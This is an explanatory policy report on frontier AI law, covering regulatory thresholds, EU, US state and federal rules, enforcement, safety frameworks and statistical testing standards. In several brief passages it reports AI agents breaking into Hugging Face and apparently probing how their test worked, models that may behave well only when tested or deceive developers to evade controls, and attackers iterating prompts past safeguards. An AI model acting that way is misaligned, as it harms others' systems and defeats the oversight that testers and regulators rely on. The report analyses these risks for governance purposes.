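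A high score can also mislead if the model saw the answers in training, as OpenAI worried had happened with one of GPT-6 Astra's hacking tests. If a legal duty began only after a bad result, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A capability trigger therefore works only if another rule requires developers to test their models, preferably with someone else checking the results.

Effective compute, a compromise between the two measures, is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. For example, if better methods let a company use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match an older model trained with 10²⁶, the new model's effective compute is 10²⁶. This corrects for more efficient training, but the result depends on the test used to compare the models. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies but not yet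 suitable for regulators, who would need a standard method and access to confidential information.

### Distance from the best current model

In their proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the leader's. They chose capability over compute or spending because capability is more directly related to risk. The threshold also moves as the field advances, without a new law every year.

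Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the scope of this standard would depend on the speed of progress. If the best models hardly improved for a year, a model would have to be nearly as good as the current leader to qualify, so few would. If progress was fast, many models would qualify because the standard from a year earlier would be easy to beat. Neither change in numbers would be strong evidence that models had become more or less dangerous. A general score can also miss a specialised model, so they suggest that a law could have several triggers, any one of which would be enough, including separate triggers for particular risks.

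Regulators could also measure distance from the frontier in compute. Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for this more easily than for a total that keeps growing. But if another company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵, and the 400-billion-parameter model would fall below it even though it was no safer than before.

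The AI Act combines a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a standard that rises as the best models improve. Kumar and Manning treat GPT-4o, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as the largest model of 2024. The example model used about as much compute, so by that measure it would have been at the frontier that year. By late 2026 its provider could reasonably argue that it was far behind the best models, although it would still be over the threshold.

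A standard that moves as stronger models appear works well if the older model was never dangerous, but badly if that model could already break into company networks, because those networks may be no better defended when a stronger model appears. A moving standard can identify the models that people understand least, and that lack of understanding is a good reason to study them. For known dangers, a fixed standard makes more sense.

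### The number of users

A model with a hundred million users can do widespread harm through ordinary mistakes, even if many other models are more capable. The AI Act's criteria for designating models therefore include reach, which the Act presumes to be high if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act also has extra rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

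User numbers are a poor guide to most of the dangers that frontier laws are meant to prevent. A rule based on them would have treated Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos as a sign of low risk. It would also miss a stolen model, or one that only the developer's own staff use. A company can also only guess, before release, how many people will use a model.

### Features of the company

Other proposals focus on the developer. In 2025 the policy researchers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier companies as a whole. They suggested identifying these companies by a feature such as how much they spend on AI research and development, rather than by the compute used for one model.

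A company-based rule suits risks that aren't tied to a single model. One security team may guard the weights of all a company's models, and the same managers decide how staff may use the unreleased ones. The rule can cover an internal model before the company has named it or finished training it. It would also apply to a large developer that released only small, distilled models, each below the compute threshold.

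Existing laws mostly combine the two approaches. California and New York apply most of their frontier duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would put some duties on every developer above that compute threshold and add others for larger companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

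Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but not what it is building. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends most of it on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has nothing to sell yet. Because it has no revenue, it would not meet the $500 million condition, nor would it be "large" under the FRONTIER Act despite its spending. Spending alone would be a better test for such a company, but it is harder to define, since a company may have to decide whether a chip or an engineer's salary counts as AI development.

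The way a law combines triggers matters as much as the triggers themselves. A law that requires a company to meet two conditions, as in California and New York, will burden fewer harmless developers than one that requires either, but it will miss more dangerous ones. Revenue above $500 million could never be enough by itself, because supermarket chains have that much, but high spending on general-purpose models could be.

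### Which triggers suit which duties?

Training compute is still the best single trigger for the first filter. Developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. Wang and colleagues' worry that companies will redesign products to avoid a technical limit is less serious when crossing the limit leads only to a notification and some tests. Wrongly including a model then does little harm, while a missed model may get no outside scrutiny at all, so the threshold should be fairly low, with a quick way out for harmless models. The EU's 10²⁵ fits this approach better than 10²⁶, provided that the Commission deals promptly with providers' objections and has enough staff for the growing number of models.

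A compute threshold now misses too much to be the only test. A second threshold based on spending would cover companies that get good results from distillation, later training or heavy computation during use. Small developers could still fall below both thresholds, so regulators also need a power like the European Commission's to designate a particular model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable. Expensive duties, such as restricting a model or delaying its release, need better evidence than compute. They should depend on what the model can do in tests and how much its safeguards reduce the danger. Spending is a better trigger for duties that concern the whole company, such as audits and computer security. User numbers can justify closer monitoring after release.

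For the 400-billion-parameter model, this would mean a notification and a set of tests. If the tests found nothing serious, the provider should be exempt from the heavier duties, even though the model is 3.6 times over the threshold. If they showed that the model could take over a defended network, the provider should have to guard the weights and restrict access, even if ten newer models were better at this.

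## What do frontier AI laws require, and do developers comply?

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds mainly has to test its models, publish its plans and report accidents. In the EU, California, New York and South Korea, it doesn't need anyone's permission to train or release a model. It also usually decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so the effect of these laws depends largely on who checks that decision.

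### The main laws

| Law | Main duties on frontier developers | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
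| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for accidents, send the results to the government | The Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying an order |
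| China: 2023 measures on generative AI | Assess and register services that could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

Illinois lawmakers passed a related law, SB 315, shortly before the first draft of a federal bill appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires.

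The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns the few lines of Article 55 into a procedure. A provider that signs the chapter writes a framework that defines risk levels and states which ones it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates the risks and adds safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report when the model goes on the market.

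California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers certain subjects, such as how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protect their model weights. The law doesn't say how low the risk has to be, or forbid a developer to go ahead with a model it considers too risky. A developer therefore complies if it follows a lax framework, but can face a penalty if it breaks a strict one. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

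The laws also define incidents differently. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the company may have had no duty to tell California. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code defines incidents more broadly. It gives developers two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

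Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others, who compared the Californian and European rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a model broke into a hundred small companies and did little damage to each, regulators might never receive a report of the pattern.

South Korea's penalty is so small that it is mostly symbolic for a frontier developer, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China relies on controlling AI services offered to the public. Before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities, which is closer to asking permission than anything in the other laws. But the assessment mainly covers illegal and politically sensitive content, and the 2023 measures don't apply to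 models that haven't been offered to the public in mainland China. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, about 26 minutes of the company's revenue. California's fine alone would give an American developer little reason to delay a profitable release, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation and worry investors. In the EU, an order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than the fine.

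### What the federal bill would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties would increase with its size.

| Developer | Duties the bill would add |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
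| Large developer | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large developer | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continuously, with a report at least every six months |

Much of this resembles SB 53, but the bill is stricter in several ways. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't comply by promising very little. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count as critical incidents even if nobody got hurt. Most penalties could reach $1 million per day of violation, although the developer with a $20 billion turnover would reach the EU's maximum only after 600 days. The June draft protected whistleblowers,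 but the summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention such protection.

Large and very large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large ones would also need an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. These organisations would need a federal licence and have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a developer couldn't hide a bad result, as some employers in New York City reportedly did with their bias audits.

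The developer would still choose its assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

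The assessor's main difficulty would be applying the bill's standard, which accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. An assessor who put the chance at 1 in 10 would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and fail the same model. Two honest assessors could disagree this much because researchers have no agreed way to turn test results into such probabilities. Under this standard, the company's profits and its customers' savings can also offset a danger to people who get neither.

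### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American state law gives officials a comparable emergency power. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons, an autonomous attack or serious crime, or a model that escapes human control. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not justify an order unless officials could show that something much worse was likely.

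The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, and then a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order after finding that the danger still exists. Anyone who violates an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A company that used all ten days might not get an answer until day 40 of an order that expires on day 45. The courts couldn't intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. Such an order could be very expensive for a company that had done nothing wrong, but a government that had to win a lawsuit first might act too late to prevent a disaster.

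The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans, but it would also leave the government with fewer options if a danger didn't fit the definition.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the clause seems to cover existing laws too, because it also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations,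 and Trahan's office says it is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

Congress had already debated a wider override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also have affected a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

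Opposition came from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, which they warned technology companies would use to challenge state laws in court. Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its override has no end date.

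The White House has also tried to stop state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a state House committee without opposition in early 2026, but the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws.

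On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would replace only state laws that protect people less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

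With a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only if someone had been injured, while federal law required them within 72 hours for a much wider range of incidents. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, and the company would then have to follow the stricter part of each. It could also compare them as a whole, but the result would be hard to predict.

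Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on his own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas Section 9 is about duties that fall mainly on a few very large developers. These companies can easily meet different reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. Different audit standards in several states would be a bigger burden, so the case for a single national rule is stronger for audits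 than for incident reports.

### Will Congress pass it?

H.R. 9925 was still a bill in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

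The midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so Trahan may still need Republican votes for a bill that keeps stricter state laws. At a debate on 1 December, neither the Utah lawmaker behind HB 286 nor the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to make some progress.

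The new Congress will also have competing proposals that go further than the FRONTIER Act, which mostly lets development continue unless the Secretary finds an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). So far the Commission has mostly used them to request information. Uuk reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and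 risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to answer these requests or gives misleading information. By early December, the Commission appeared not to have fined any provider or ordered one to change or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the absence of fines doesn't show that the companies complied or that the Commission is unwilling to punish them.

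In an open letter, a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers if the answers are unsatisfactory. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves. The AI Office needs its own experts and access to discover whether a company has understated its training compute or described a weak test as thorough, and the signatories want the EU to build that capacity.

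The first public accusation that a developer had broken California's SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a High cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

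No penalty seems to have followed. The dispute shows a difficulty with requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a framework is unclear, the company that wrote it can later choose the more convenient reading. An outside auditor could object to that reading, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

### How good are the safety frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria were drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a figure for how much risk they would tolerate or said which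 capabilities would make them pause development.

The scores depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. AI developers lack the decades of failure data that nuclear engineers have, so some of the missing numbers would have been guesses. The study also graded documents, and a company's practices may be better or worse than its framework suggests. But California's law requires companies to follow these documents, so if a framework doesn't specify when the company would pause, a prosecutor can't accuse the company of failing to pause.

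### Would voluntary promises do?

Companies made safety promises before any frontier law required them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues compared the public conduct of 16 companies with what they had promised the US government in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores covered only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their weights, but the public couldn't tell whether they had.

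A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed this pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company's reasoning is understandable, since a careless developer may end up with the most advanced model if a careful one stops. But this is an argument for a rule that binds both companies, since each might accept a pause if it knew the other would pause too.

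Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which allows it to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to explain its decision to the AI Office and can't remove the requirement by rewriting its policy. It could withdraw from the Code, but Article 55 of the AI Act would still apply.

The US government has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. Shortly before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger.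 That risk may deter companies, but it depends on who is president.

The best evidence for voluntary action comes from the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the same report. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

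No law required these pauses, which must have been expensive. The companies acted within weeks, while Congress has spent months on a bill that may not pass. The companies' engineers also knew which training runs were dangerous, so they could stop those and let safer work continue. An official with less information might have stopped too much or too little.

But these pauses came after models had attacked other people's computers, when the companies were already facing public criticism, so they are weak evidence that a developer would stop because of a worrying test result that nobody outside the company had seen. Each company also chose how long to pause and what counted as safe enough to continue. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than two months after announcing its widest pause. No American law required anyone outside the company to confirm that the new safeguards worked.

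## Can standards be written for each kind of AI?

Outsiders need an agreed method to confirm that a company's safeguards work, and laws rarely provide one. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from a high-risk system, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a model whose benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but neither specifies what engineers should measure. A technical standard turns a general duty into steps that someone can check.

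### What a standard adds to a law

A law might require Epic's sepsis model to be appropriately accurate, while a standard could require the company to test it on, say, 5,000 patients at each of three hospitals that supplied no training data, report how many alarms were false, and repeat the tests after every major update. Such tests would probably have revealed that the first version did worse at other hospitals than Epic's own figures suggested. The standard would still need to set a limit on how many false alarms are acceptable.

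EU legislators write the "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards organisations, as the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985. The Commission requests a standard, experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

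From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026), about another EU law, explains that a regulator treats such a product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. A company can ignore the standard, but then it must show by other means that it meets the law. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

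### The European standards for high-risk systems

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European standards for AI. The Commission sent them a first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. On 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first citation of a standard under the AI Act. This standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. No second citation seems to have followed by early December.

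The other drafts were at very different stages a year earlier, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

| Subject | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Open for public comment until 22 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for a preview before public comment |
| Risk management | Experts still settling objections to the draft |
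| Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Work in progress under newly approved scopes |
| Quality of datasets | Working draft expected in December |
| Managing bias | Working draft expected in December |

The committee first finished its work on Article 17, which requires a provider to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing and incident reports. This subject depends least on AI, and many industries have long written such procedures. The drafts on data and bias, which bear most directly on a case like the Dutch benefits scandal, were among the furthest behind. A company selling a benefits model can now follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but no cited standard covers how to examine citizenship as an input.

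The experts agreed on the quality management draft on 14 October 2025, and the Commission cited it about a year later. At that pace, the experts would have needed to agree on the remaining drafts by about the end of November 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Why the standards were late

European standards take about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). At that pace, the standards requested in 2023 would be ready in 2029, but the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to cut the average to four years, which would still have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable.

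The experts also began before they knew the final law, as the Commission made its first request a year before the EU adopted the Act. JTC 21 could not simply copy international standards either. In late 2024 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission about reports from the Commission's own research centre that important parts of the international work did not match the Act. The European Commission (2025) answered that its request had clear provisions on how European and international standards should relate, and that it had been active in clarifying the problems.

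In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work tried to speed up the standards. It allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a final formal vote if the vote after public comment was positive, and asked small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some of the committee's experts objected. Small groups can agree faster, but fewer people have a say in a document that will determine how companies comply with the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported in May that the full set of standards was still not expected before late 2026.

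### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

When companies want a certificate, they now often use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and possible effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that it has done so.

The certificate covers how the organisation is managed, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy or limit on bias for its products. A certified company could therefore sell the hiring tool that failed the four-fifths test, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

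Another problem is that standards define risk differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO's general guidance defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include opportunities, while its safety guidance is about the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO/IEC 42001 builds on the general definition but adds an assessment of effects on individuals and society. A company that thinks mainly of its own objectives might worry that a rejected applicant will sue, and overlook the harm to applicants who never find out why they were rejected.

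### How many tests are enough?

Ideally, a product standard would state how often the product may fail. Levy and Perl (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026) point out that no major AI law does this. They note that aviation allows a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate for AI and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system meets that rate.

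The amount of testing required can be worked out with a little probability. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose it passes them all. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that would have produced it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

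| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

It therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If the system fails once, the total required rises to about 47,000. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

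Aviation engineers can't prove safety this way either, since three billion hours is more than 340,000 years. They also rely on DO-178, a standard that controls how they write software and lets them trace every requirement through to the finished code. Developers of neural networks can't do the same, because a network's behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions.

Still, 30,000 tests are feasible for some fixed tasks. Software that detects fractures in X-rays takes a limited kind of input, and doctors can usually establish the right answer. If the test images are a random sample of those the software will be used on, the bound is meaningful. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method, which makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often they cause an error, on an automatic braking system. In earlier work on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the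 method's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But the method assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, which isn't true for every kind of input, and it tests variations on known cases rather than new situations.

Some high-risk systems don't meet these conditions even though their task is fixed. An employer that tests a hiring tool never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so nobody can count all the tool's mistakes. The bound is also much weaker for a small group, such as the triage assistant's breathless older patients. If they make up 1% of 30,000 test cases, the assistant could get all 300 of their cases right and still fail one in a hundred of these patients in practice.

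### Where the calculation breaks down

Testers of a general chat model have no agreed population of cases to sample from. Passing 30,000 tests on contracts puts no limit on how often the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Results can also depend on how the tests are worded. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Strictly speaking, earlier passes no longer count once someone updates or fine-tunes the model.

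The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure. A model whose safeguards fail for one harmful request in a million has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 random tests. But an attacker can try variations automatically, keep the ones that get closest, and publish the wording that works. The failure rate may then be close to 100% for everyone who copies it. Levy and Perl deliberately leave attacks out of their method, so the method suits a braking system better than a model that criminals want to misuse.

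Finally, testers have to assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. An X-ray program can't tell the two apart, but a frontier model might be able to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test worked. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will make the bound smaller but no more likely to hold in real use. Testers could disguise the tests or monitor the model in use, but neither would give them a simple formula like 3/*n*.

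### Guidance for general-purpose models

Existing guidance on general-purpose models is mostly about what developers should do, because nobody can certify such a model with a fixed number of tests. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile to supplement its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile describes 12 risks, including false statements, loss of privacy and help with weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. Companies can choose which actions are relevant to them, which makes the profile useful to many kinds of organisation, but an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

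The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity publishes a profile for developers of general-purpose models. It follows the structure of NIST's framework but prioritizes some tasks, such as setting limits on acceptable risk, looking for foreseeable misuse and testing the model as an attacker would. It also assigns each task to the companies in the supply chain that have the information and ability to do it. This suits products such as the triage assistant, which no company can check alone. But the profile is voluntary, and developers choose their own risk limits.

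The EU's Code of Practice has more legal weight. The AI Act lets providers rely on it only until a harmonised standard exists, but such a standard may take a long time because the Commission's requests to JTC 21 cover high-risk systems.

Parts of the Code need further explanation before a company can follow them. Commitment 8 requires a provider to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, namely oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, analyses this one commitment and turns the part about roles into a detailed checklist. An inspector can easily check whether a named person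 holds each role, but it is much harder to check whether employees feel able to delay a profitable release.

### What a frontier standard would have to settle

For an established product, engineers can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a standard that legislators have approved. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, say that engineers cannot do this for the newest general-purpose models. They wrote a catalogue of risks and safety measures that standards committees can copy freely, and labelled some of the measures "experimental" because researchers know too little about their drawbacks.

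The European Commission's standardisation request defined the state of the art as methods "accepted as good practice", which doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. A committee writing a frontier standard on this basis might have to leave out promising safeguards because they are new. If it included them anyway, companies might spend years following a method that turned out not to work.

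Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risks into three types. In the first, scientists don't agree on what works. In the second, developers' methods conflict with established risk management. In the third, everyone agrees on what to do, but companies do it badly or not at all. A standard can help most with the third type, because it can make an accepted practice compulsory. It can't create scientific agreement, and if a committee writes the wrong side of a dispute into a standard, the mistake may become harder to correct.

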